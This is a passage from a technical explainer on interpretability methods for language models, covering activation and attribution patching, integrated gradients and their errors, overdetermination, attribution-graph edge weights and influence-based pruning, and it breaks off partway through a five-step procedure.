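For a whole task, Marks and colleagues average a node's effect over many inputs, which hides some of its effects on individual inputs. A node that raises the metric by 1 on half the sentences and lowers it by 1 on the rest gets a score of zero, and a node that has a large effect on one sentence and none on the others gets a small score. Kramár and colleagues observed nodes that responded only to one particular name. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer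 Language Models*, found that their circuits lacked many features that detect single words, generally because the word occurred in only one of their sentences.

### Choosing the replacement value

When the replacement activation comes from a second sentence, the total effect reflects only what differs between the two sentences. Suppose a feature for nouns in general is equally active on "teacher" and "teachers". Overwriting it changes nothing, so its total effect is zero, even if the model could not predict a verb without it. Setting the feature to zero instead measures the effect of removing it, which may be large for the noun feature. A third option is to replace the activation with its mean over a sample of text, which measures what this input adds to the typical case.

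Setting a node to either zero or its mean can put the network into a state it would never otherwise reach. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda about two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a combination that no input produces. Zero is no better for most neurons, since there is no reason for it to be their normal value. Hanna and Mueller argue that SAE features are different, because a feature is only active when it makes part of the activation vector differ from that vector's mean. Most features are off on nearly all text, so zero is their most common value. The argument is weaker for the few features that are on most of the time, and it doesn't cover error nodes, which are almost never zero.

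One can also run "The teachers" and insert the node's value from the singular sentence. Kramár and colleagues distinguish these two directions for tasks where the behaviour occurs on only one of the inputs. Noising means running the input that shows the behaviour and inserting a value from the other input, which tests whether the node is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising means running the other input and inserting the value from the first, which tests whether the node is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give very different results when several nodes do the same job.

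When the replacement is zero, the formula above gives a negative effect for a feature that supports the behaviour, because removing the feature lowers the metric. Hanna and Mueller write their estimate with the opposite sign, as activation times slope, but the scores in their circuit diagram use the same sign as the formula above, so features with negative scores raise the metric.

### Choosing the metric

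For the two verbs, the difference in log probability equals the difference in logits, because each log probability is the token's logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. Kramár and colleagues instead use the negative log probability of the correct token, partly because a logit difference also depends on which wrong answer the researcher picked. Some tasks have several plausible continuations and no obvious wrong one.

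Hanna and Mueller use a difference in plain probabilities. They study "garden path" sentences, which lead the reader towards one structure and may turn out to have another. If a sentence begins "After the politician signed the bill", a comma next means that the politician signed the bill, while "was" means that "the bill" begins a new clause. Their metric is the probability of the first continuation minus that of the second. This metric gives more weight to inputs on which the model is undecided, because the same shift in the logits changes a probability of 0.5 much more than one of 0.99.

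It also only works if the model was likely to produce one of the two words. For one type of sentence, such as "The woman shown the mail", the model's most likely next word was "to", which doesn't settle the structure. Hanna and Mueller dropped that type from the rest of the study. They could easily have computed a total effect on the model's preference between two unlikely words, but it would have been hard to interpret.

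### Exact patching

Activation patching computes a node's total effect directly, without approximation, but it requires a separate run of the model for every node. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, which has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

SAE features are more manageable, because inactive ones have no effect when the replacement is zero and can be skipped. Marks and colleagues' figures for their 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M add up to about 1,860 active features per token. A six-token sentence therefore has around 11,000 active feature nodes and would take as many runs. That is feasible for one sentence and a small model, but far too slow for a task with hundreds of sentences or for the thousands of automatically discovered behaviours that Marks and colleagues also study.

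### Attribution patching

The usual shortcut is attribution patching. It replaces the second run of the model by a straight-line guess, multiplying the change in the node by the slope of the metric at the clean value:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{atp}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

One forward pass on each input gives the changes, and one backward pass from the metric gives the slopes. These three passes cover every node in the model, however many there are. If the plural feature goes from 0.5 to 4.5 and the slope at 0.5 is 0.25, the estimate is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. This is a little lower than the exact effect in the invented example, 1.2, because the slope increases between 0.5 and 4.5.

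Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the guess can miss an important node altogether. One is saturation. If an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, a tiny change in the head's inputs makes almost no difference, so the slope is close to zero. A large change might still move the attention elsewhere. More generally, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that any node whose slope is near zero at the clean value will get a small score, no matter how much the node matters.

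The other is cancellation. Suppose a node has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01. A 10% error in one part has become a 90% error in the total.

To correct for saturation, they propose recomputing the attention pattern exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it, which takes less compute than two more forward passes. To correct for cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. They report that the cancellations depend heavily on the particular prompts, so the second correction helps less when averaging over many prompts.

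They generally advise using attribution patching to shortlist nodes and then patching those nodes exactly. This catches nodes that the estimate overrates but misses underrated nodes left off the list, so they also patch random groups of the remaining nodes to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

### Integrated gradients

A more accurate estimate takes the slope at several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$:

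$$\hat{E}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha \in \left\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right\}.$$

The name comes from calculus. The exact effect of changing one node is the integral of the slope along the line from the node's old value to its new one, and the average over ten points approximates that integral. Marks and colleagues left out the factor $1/N$ in an early version of their paper. Without that factor, every estimate would be ten times too large.

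The model has to run again at every point, and nodes can share runs only if they don't feed into one another. For Pythia-70M, this takes at most 190 forward and backward passes, ten for each SAE, whereas exact patching takes about 11,000 runs on a six-token sentence.

When features at one place share a run, they all move along the line together, so the slope for each comes from a model in which its neighbours have changed too. Strictly speaking, the result is each feature's share of a joint change rather than the effect of changing it alone. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes another version of the method, which moves the whole input from one sentence to the other. This version needs only one set of runs for the entire model, but everything upstream of a feature changes as well.

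### How accurate the estimates are

To check the estimates, Marks and colleagues computed the exact effects of their SAE features and errors for 30 sentences. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the layer 0 MLP and in the early layers' residual stream. Integrated gradients improved those estimates considerably, and Marks and colleagues used this method for their circuits. They show the comparison in scatter plots but don't give an error rate.

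Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer an explanation that fits this pattern. They write the error as a Taylor series, where $\delta$ is the change in the node and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric:

$$E - \hat{E}_{\text{atp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

The curvature in $H$ depends on the whole network after the node, so more layers can contribute to it when the node is in an early layer. Zhang and Wang found this curvature to be 2 to 66 times as large as that of the node's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it.

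They also measured the errors on larger models, mostly for attention heads and neurons. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of the exact effects. The estimates in the middle column include the second-order term above, which raises the compute to about three times that of a single backward pass.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
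|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | Too expensive |

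On the indirect-object task, where the model has to work out which of two people received something, integrated gradients removes most of the error in three of the four models small enough to test. It barely helps on factual recall, which is surprising because with enough steps the method should converge on the exact effect of each head. Either the metric changes very unevenly along the line, or something else makes the two measurements differ. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrating for each head separately would take about 25 days of GPU time per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

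A single bad estimate can change a circuit. In GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding the second-order term raised it to 12th. Zhang and Wang use the size of this term relative to the first estimate as a warning sign, and it flagged this head.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the errors tend not to cancel out. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component misjudged on one prompt is usually misjudged similarly on others from the same task. This consistency let them correct the errors by patching the components exactly on a few prompts, measuring how far off each component's estimate typically was, and adjusting its estimates on the remaining prompts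 by that amount. On factual recall, the correction cut the error in the average effects by 75 to 79%. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tests a fix that takes less compute, which is to use the slope halfway between the two values. The resulting estimate would be exact if the metric were a quadratic function of the node, and it was close in the study's measurements of patching a whole state.

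An older, often-quoted result seems to show the opposite. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared exact and estimated effects for edges and found a weak relationship, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 and a best-fit slope of 0.531. It concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The weak correlation is more worrying than the slope, which doesn't really show that the estimates are too large, because two sets of numbers with the same spread and an $R^2$ of 0.27 would give a slope of about 0.52.

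The accuracy of the estimates also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one model, but in the other the estimates failed to capture the size of the effects. The estimates therefore need to be checked on each new model by patching at least a sample of nodes exactly.

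### Two causes that hide each other

Exact patching removes estimation errors, but the definition of a total effect can still give strange results. Mueller illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy, known as overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. It would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

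The same thing can happen with two features that feed a third quantity with an upper limit, say

$$B = \min(1,\; A_1 + A_2).$$

If both features have an activation of 1, then $B$ is 1. Setting either of them to zero leaves $B$ at 1, so each has a total effect of zero, although together they produce all of $B$. Attribution patching also gives each an effect of zero, because the slope is zero.

Integrated gradients gives a different result if the two features are at the same place and move together. Their sum then falls from 2 to 0, and $B$ responds during the second half of the path, so each feature gets half the credit. This approximation, used to save compute, therefore picks up some causes that exact patching of single nodes misses, but it can't do this for features in different layers.

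A related case is preemption, where one component keeps another from acting. Researchers have found "backup" attention heads in language models that take over when the head that normally does the job is removed. Mueller writes that ablation would find the main component but miss its backup. That is right if the backup compensates only partly for the loss. If it compensated fully, removing the main component would leave the output unchanged. The main component's total effect would then be zero too, because the definition of total effect lets everything downstream respond to the removal.

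According to Mueller, researchers had documented backup heads as of 2024, but nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to one another, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. But one can often prune a network heavily with little loss of performance, which suggests a lot of redundancy.

Mueller argues that the nodes a circuit misses may not be random, which makes their loss harder to accept in exchange for a readable circuit. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, circuits will systematically leave out the more redundant kinds. Effects in a network come in degrees, but this doesn't help much, because researchers usually choose a cut-off and treat everything below it as irrelevant.

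The most practical remedy is to patch in both directions, which Mueller takes from work by Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda. If both features start at zero, switching on either one alone raises $B$ from 0 to 1, which reveals both causes. But this direction misses the causes when $B$ needs both features, as in $B = \max(0, A_1 + A_2 - 1)$. Switching on only one then does nothing, while removing either from the active pair lowers $B$ to 0. A search that keeps a node if it matters in either direction finds the causes in both examples.

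Testing groups of nodes would be more thorough, but 11,000 nodes already make more than 60 million pairs. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up the group one node at a time. Varied inputs also help, because a feature for geography and one for politics may be interchangeable when the model predicts the name of a country but not on other texts.

### Chains that do not carry through

A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down the mountain and ducks. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would have been safe without it.

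A feature A might strongly activate B, which raises the metric, but also trigger something else that cancels B's contribution. A's total effect on the metric is then close to zero, even though A affects B and B affects the metric. Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which such a chain guarantees that A affects the metric. One set requires that A can bring B to any of its possible values, and that every path from A to the metric passes through B. Single features will rarely meet these conditions, because each has many inputs and there are usually many paths around it. The full residual stream vector after a layer comes closer to being such a bottleneck, but nobody can interpret it as a single concept.

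Marks and colleagues select nodes by their effect on the output, so their circuits can leave out the steps that produce an important feature. In one circuit, for how Pythia-70M predicts "4" after a list with items 1, 2 and 3, a layer-3 feature for the next item in a sequence has no incoming edges.

Mueller then ran the same method using the activation of that feature as the metric, instead of a score for the next token. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in layer 0, features for sequences of numbers in layer 1, and features for increasing sequences in layer 2. A parallel chain started from commas and led to features for comma-separated lists of numbers. The circuit also suggested that the layer-3 feature deals mainly with numbers rather than with sequences in general.

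The results also included some clutter, such as features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflected the sample of texts more than how the model counts. Repeating this for every feature in a circuit would soon make the graph too large to read. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local causes anyway, and using more varied texts to remove the incidental ones.

Both scores are correct for A, since overwriting it changes B but not the next word. The effect on the output may be all that matters to someone who wants to edit the model's behaviour. But someone who wants to know whether the model reaches its answer in a sensible way, and will keep doing so on other inputs, also needs to know what produced B.

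## The direct effect of an edge and how direct effects add up

A circuit needs edges as well as nodes to show how a feature came to be active. In an attribution graph, the weight of an edge is a direct effect, which Hanna and Ameisen define as the source's effect on the target's value, "unmediated by other nodes". In the accountant circuit, the accountant features raise the logit of "an" partly through the features for the articles, and this part of their effect is indirect. Their direct effect is what they add to the logit without going through any other feature.

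"Other nodes" here means other nodes in the graph, so the same route through the model can be direct in one graph and indirect in another. Suppose a feature at an early word affects a feature at the last word through an attention head. Dunefsky and colleagues treat heads as nodes, so their graph would have one edge into the head and another out of it. Ameisen and colleagues don't, so their graph would have a single edge between the two features. A node's total effect includes every route, so it doesn't depend on which parts of the model are treated as nodes.

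A direct edge can therefore cover a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" activate features that promote an acronym with a D in the right place, and these raise the logit of "DAG". The "Digital" features also have direct edges to that logit, which represent whatever attention heads carry from "Digital" to the end of the prompt without going through any MLP feature, possibly through several heads in a row.

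### The edge weight in an attribution graph

For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$, the weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount that each unit of activation adds to the target's preactivation. On its way to the target's encoder, the source's decoder vector can take many routes. At each layer it can stay in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or go through an attention head $h$. The head multiplies it by the matrix $W_O^h W_V^h$ and by the attention weight, and delivers the result to the same position or a later one.

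Each route $p$ therefore amounts to a single matrix $\pi_p$, the product of its steps. Writing $e_t$ for the target's encoder vector and $d_s^{\ell}$ for the decoder vector with which the source contributes to layer $\ell$, the weight is a sum over all the routes:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\;\sum_{p}\; e_t^{T}\,\pi_p\, d_s^{\ell}.$$

The outer sum is needed because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to every layer from its own, $\ell_s$, to the one just before the target's layer, $\ell_t$. With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term. The formula omits the normalisation denominators, which multiply the steps by further constants.

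As an invented example, take a source at "Digital" with an activation of 3 and a target at the last word. Every route between different positions goes through at least one head. Suppose only two heads matter. The first head's attention from the last word to "Digital" is 0.6, and after this head transforms the source's decoder vector, the dot product with the target's encoder vector is 1.5. For the second head, the attention is 0.1 and the dot product is 2. Then $w$ is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the edge weight is 3 × 1.1 = 3.3.

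With the attention patterns and denominators fixed, this weight is exact: doubling the source's activation would add exactly another 3.3 to the target's preactivation.

This exactness makes some experiments less informative than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if researchers freeze the attention patterns and change a source feature, the result is nearly guaranteed to agree with the direct edge, and is guaranteed to agree if they apply the change at every layer up to the target's. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, then weakening A will weaken B almost by construction. Checking whether C also weakens is a real test, because that depends on how the original model responds to the change in B.

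### One backward pass for each target

The number of routes grows very quickly with the number of layers, so nobody lists them one by one. A backward pass adds them all up at once, as follows:

1. Start at the target with its encoder vector, which is the derivative of the preactivation with respect to the MLP's input.
2. Move down one layer at a time. The residual connection passes the vector down unchanged. Each head multiplies it by the transpose of $W_O^h W_V^h$ and by its attention weights, and adds the results at the positions the head attended to.
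3. Don't go through any MLP or transcoder, because that route would pass through another node.

This leaves a vector $g$ at every earlier layer and position, summed over all routes from there to the target. The edge from an embedding or error node is the dot product of its vector with $g$. The edge from a feature is the feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with $g$. A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it contributes to, and its edge is the sum of these terms.

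If the target is a logit, Hanna and Ameisen start from the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector, so they measure the logit relative to the average logit.

Dunefsky and colleagues also let the backward pass continue through transcoder features. When it goes through a feature with decoder vector $d_i$ and encoder vector $e_i$, the vector $g$ becomes $(g\cdot d_i)\,e_i$, which measures what reaches the original target through that feature. They keep only the paths with the largest contributions at each step and then merge them into a graph. Many paths share a stretch next to the target, so their program counts each shared stretch only once. An edge in the merged graph gives a contribution to the final target, whereas an edge in an attribution graph gives a contribution to the next node.

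### The part of a weight that stays the same on every prompt

If the source and target are at the same position, one route stays in the residual stream all the way. It involves no attention, so apart from the normalisation, its contribution to $w$ depends only on the trained weights:

$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\ell}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. You can compute it without running the model, so you could try to use virtual weights to draw one graph that holds for all prompts.

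Virtual weights suffer from interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, even if the two are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights came from features with no clear connection to games. Ameisen and colleagues also sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active at the same time.

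Their remedy is to multiply the virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. For the game feature, many more of the top connections then made sense. But a tiny virtual weight can now get a high score if the two features often occur together, so the ranking partly reflects which concepts turn up in the same texts. Inhibition is also a problem. A source that reliably switches the target off is never active at the same time as the target, so its score is zero.

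Attribution graphs include only features that are active on the prompt. This avoids most of this interference, but it means each graph describes only that prompt.

### Adding up the incoming edges

The edges into a feature, plus any bias, add up to its preactivation. Ameisen and colleagues leave out the bias because their encoder has none. The Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have biases in both the encoder and the decoder. These biases add to the preactivation without appearing as nodes.

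Since edges can be negative, a single edge can be larger than the total. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small, using SAEs for the attention outputs and transcoders for the MLPs. The example is a feature that is active inside square brackets, studied on the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". Its main source was a first-layer feature for opening brackets, which contributed 104% of the activation at the "1"s, 103% at the "2" and 314% at the "3". By the "3", the inner bracket has closed, and a feature for closing brackets cancels much of the contribution from the opening ones. Someone who saw only the positive edges would therefore expect far more activation at the "3" than there is.

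Additivity also limits what a feature can compute from its inputs in one step. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a feature that is supposed to be active whenever two numbers add up to 5. If each number contributes a fixed amount to the preactivation $h$, then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

The feature should be active on both sums on the left. But if both of their preactivations are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature will also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A model that adds correctly therefore needs intermediate features between the two numbers and their sum, and an attribution graph that connected the numbers directly to the sum would leave those features out.

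### A worked example

A small invented graph has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, four features, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, one logit, and no biases. The features contribute +1, −1, +4 and +0.25 to the logit, which is therefore 4.25. Features $a$ and $b$ each have an activation of 1 and also contribute +2 to $c$, giving it an activation of 4. Input $x_1$ feeds $a$ and $d$, and $x_2$ feeds $b$.

The last column shows how far the logit falls if we set the node to zero and recompute everything after it. This is the total effect with the sign reversed, so a positive number means the node supports the output.

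| Node | Direct effect on the logit | Effect through other features | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | +1 | +2 through $c$ | 3 |
| $b$ | −1 | +2 through $c$ | 1 |
| $c$ | +4 | None | 4 |
| $d$ | +0.25 | None | 0.25 |
| $x_1$ | None | +3 through $a$, +0.25 through $d$ | 3.25 |
| $x_2$ | None | +1 through $b$ | 1 |

Feature $b$ shows why one edge is not enough to judge a node. Its direct edge to the logit is negative, but removing $b$ lowers the logit by 1, because $c$'s contribution to the logit falls by more than the direct edge was subtracting.

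The direct effects on the logit add up to 4.25, and so do the total effects of the two inputs. The total effects of the four features add up to 8.25 because they count the 4 that reaches the logit through $c$ twice, once for $c$ and again for $a$ and $b$. The total effect of $c$ is 94% of the logit and that of $a$ is 71%, but these shares overlap, so they can't be added as separate contributions. In a linear graph, the total effects of a set of nodes add up to the output only if every path crosses the set exactly once. The two inputs are such a set, and so are $a$, $b$ and $d$.

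Ge and colleagues prove the result for the inputs of a graph of any size. An active feature's ReLU passes on the sum of its inputs unchanged, so one can replace each active feature by its inputs, and those by theirs, until only the starting points remain, which are the nodes without incoming edges. Each starting point contributes its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it. Ge and colleagues' theorem leaves out bias terms, but their encoders have biases, so the sum is exact only if the biases also count as starting points. Error nodes in an attribution graph are starting points too, so part of the sum usually comes from vectors that nobody can label.

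Now suppose the transcoder's dictionary has no feature for $c$. The attribution graph then has an error node that contributes +4 to the logit and has no incoming edges. The paths from $a$ and $b$ through $c$ are gone, so their total effects in this graph are 1 and −1. The model hasn't changed, but $b$ now appears to oppose the output overall.

If $c$ were a linear step without a node of its own, such as an attention head, the totals would stay at 3 and 1. The direct edges from $a$ and $b$ to the logit would be +3 and +1, so the edge from $b$ would change sign only because the graph had one fewer node.

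### When a feature switches off

Now suppose $c$ has a JumpReLU with a threshold of 3, so it is active only if its preactivation is above 3. On this prompt the preactivation is 4, so the activation is still 4, and every edge in the graph has the same weight as before.

If we remove $a$, the preactivation of $c$ falls to 2, which is below the threshold, so $c$ switches off. The logit is then the sum of −1 from $b$ and +0.25 from $d$, which is −0.75. Removing $a$ therefore lowers the logit by 5 rather than 3, and removing only $b$ lowers it by 3 rather than 1. The effects of the inputs no longer add up either, because removing $x_1$ lowers the logit by 5.25 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by only 4.25.

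The value of the edge from $a$ to $c$ was right, since removing $a$ lowered $c$'s preactivation by exactly 2. The linear sum fails at the next step, $c$'s activation function. The sum still works for smaller changes. For example, reducing $a$ by 40% leaves $c$ with a preactivation of 3.2, and the logit falls by 1.2, which is 40% of 3.

An ordinary ReLU can cause an error in the opposite direction. If a feature receives +5 and +2 and has a bias of −3, its activation is 4. Without the +5, its preactivation is −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, so its activation falls by 4 instead of 5. Removing a node can also switch on features that were inactive on the original prompt. These features have no nodes in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues mention them as one reason an intervention may have a weaker effect than the graph predicts.

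Ge and colleagues acknowledge this limit but still use the sum over the inputs to measure how much of the output a smaller graph explains, without running the model again. They see this as an advantage, since removing components can set off backup behaviour that distorts the measurement. The sum avoids this problem because it doesn't measure what would happen if the other components were removed, but for the same reason it misses features that would switch off. In the example without $a$, the remaining paths add up to −1 + 2 + 0.25 = 1.25, but the logit is really −0.75.

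### Edges that measure an effect on the output

The paper on *circuit-tracer* describes the edges of feature circuits in general as direct effects on the target's activation. That is true of attribution graphs, but Marks and colleagues score an edge by its effect on the metric. For an edge between neighbouring parts of the model, from source $s$ to target $t$, their estimate is

$$\hat{E}(s\to t) = \nabla_t m \cdot \nabla_s t \cdot (s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{clean}}).$$

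From right to left, this is the change in the source, times the change in the target per unit change in the source, times the change in the metric per unit change in the target. It approximates an experiment that sets the target to the value it would have if the source were patched, but leaves alone everything else that the source feeds directly. Like the gradient estimates for nodes, it assumes that the slopes stay constant over the whole change.

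Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plural-noun feature activates at 0.5 on "The teacher" and 4.5 on "The teachers", a difference of 4. Each unit of that activation adds 0.5 to the activation of a later feature for plural verbs, and each unit of the verb feature's activation adds 0.3 to the metric. The edge's score is 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6. If the verb feature had no effect on the metric, the score would be zero, no matter how strongly the noun feature activated it.

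An attribution graph for "The teacher" alone would give the edge a different value, even if the connection had the same strength, 0.5. The value would be that strength times the noun feature's activation on the prompt, also 0.5, which gives 0.25 whether or not the verb feature affected the output.

In the earlier graph with four features and no threshold on $c$, the edge from $x_1$ to $a$ has an attribution-graph weight of 1, because $x_1$ contributes 1 to $a$. Scored by its effect on the logit, the same edge scores 3, because each unit of $a$ adds 3 to the logit (counting what is lost on removal as positive). In a linear graph, the logit-effect scores of the edges into each feature add up to the same total as those of the edges out of it. The edge into $a$ scores 3, and the edges from $a$ to the logit and to $c$ score 1 and 2. The edges into $c$ from $a$ and $b$ score 2 each, and the total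 out of $c$ is 4.

All the edges in a Marks-style circuit therefore have the same unit, and one can compare an edge near the input with one near the output. In an attribution graph, a weight of 2 may be most of the input to one feature and a negligible part of the input to another, so the influence scores used for pruning start by normalising the edges into each node.

When the target is an error node, $t$ is a vector, and differentiating it directly would take a separate backward pass for each entry. Marks and colleagues avoid this by first computing the gradient of the metric with respect to the error and treating it as a constant. The dot product of this gradient with the error is a single number, so one more backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every source.

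### Subtracting the paths through other nodes

Marks and colleagues have SAEs on the residual stream after every layer, so their edges never skip a layer. An edge runs from the residual stream to the attention block or the MLP, from either of these to the next residual stream, or from one residual stream to the next. Edges between residual streams need a correction. The derivative of a feature in the next residual stream with respect to one in the current stream includes everything that goes through the attention and MLP nodes, and those paths already have edges of their own. The corrected score is

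$$\hat{E}(s\to t) = \nabla_t m\left(\nabla_s t - \sum_{r}\nabla_r t\,\nabla_s r\right)(s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $r$ runs over the nodes in between. If the sum includes every feature and error of the attention block and the MLP, what remains is the part that the residual connection copies directly from one layer to the next.

This works for the Pythia models, where attention and the MLP run in parallel. In GPT-2, the MLP also receives the output of the attention block in its own layer. David, who describes a replication with GPT-2 small on the forum LessWrong, lists the extra paths this creates. The edge from the residual stream to the MLP needs a correction for the effect that passes through attention, and the edge from attention to the next residual stream needs one for the effect that passes through the MLP. Three indirect paths now connect one residual stream to the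 next: through attention, through the MLP, and through both in turn.

It is easy to double-count the path through both attention and the MLP when subtracting the indirect paths. Suppose the direct path has slope 1, and the indirect paths have slopes 0.2 through attention alone, 0.3 through the MLP alone and 0.1 through both. The full derivative is 1.6. If each derivative in the sum includes all available routes, the attention term is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the MLP term is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Subtracting both terms leaves 0.9 instead of 1. In a model like GPT-2, one of the derivatives in each product therefore has to exclude routes through the other block, so that each path is subtracted only once.

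Even when computed correctly, the edges may not explain much. David looked at the most important feature for the next token on each of five prompts. Only two clearly matched the model's prediction: one for closing brackets after "Copyright (C", and one for the word "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". The strongest edges into each of these two features came from two nodes with no clear meaning and one that seemed to be about casual exclamations. At least two of the three nodes were the same for both features.

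David concludes that SAEs describe each place in the model too locally to give a full explanation, and that circuits need something like cross-layer transcoders. Five prompts are not much evidence for such a general claim, and the scoring may also have contributed to the result. David used single prompts and multiplied each feature's whole activation by its slope, with the model's loss as the metric. Without a second sentence to compare against, a feature that is active on almost any text keeps its full score, which could explain why the same unhelpful nodes fed both a bracket and a question.

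## Pruning the graph until it can be read

A complete attribution graph is too large to read. Even for the 18-layer model, a 20-token prompt produces around 2,000 nodes and can produce millions of edges. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active features per token, so the same prompt would have about 4,700 feature nodes.

Most of these features hardly affect the prediction of the next word. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) ran two small models with only some of their active transcoder features. Keeping the 100 features with the largest estimated effects reproduced the original predictions about as well as keeping 4,000 active features chosen at random. Pruning keeps the small part of the graph that has most of the effect on the prediction and removes the rest.

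### Cutting off small effects

The simplest way to prune is to choose a threshold and remove everything below it. Marks and colleagues keep a node if the absolute value of its total effect on the metric is above a threshold $T_N$. They then keep an edge between two remaining nodes if the absolute value of its effect on the metric is above a second threshold, $T_E$. Because they use absolute values, the circuit also includes nodes that work against the model's answer.

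For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues set $T_N$ to 0.1 to limit how many features they had to label by hand. This left 86 nodes. If the metric is a difference in log probabilities, an effect of 0.1 changes the odds between the two verbs by about 11%, so no single discarded node matters much. But the combined effect is large. When they set every node outside the circuit to its average value, the model kept only 21% of its performance on the task.

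A fixed threshold suits this kind of circuit because all its effects are in the same unit. The edge weights in an attribution graph can't be compared across targets. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) nevertheless removes every edge whose absolute weight is below a small threshold $\epsilon$. This rule can remove one feature's main input while keeping a negligible input to another. It also doesn't account for the target's downstream effects, so a strong edge between two features can survive even if neither affects the answer.

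### Influence

Ameisen and colleagues avoid both problems. They express each edge as a share of its target's input, and then follow these shares back from the logits. The resulting score for a node is its influence, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, where $A_{ts}$ is the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$.
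2. Add up the paths between every pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ contains the total strength of all paths with two edges, $A^3$ of those with three, and so on. The sum of them all is
$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$
3. Average the rows of $B$ that belong to the logits, weighting each by the probability $p_t$ of its token. The influence of node $s$ is therefore $\sum_t p_t B_{ts}$.
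4. Rank the nodes by influence, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total.
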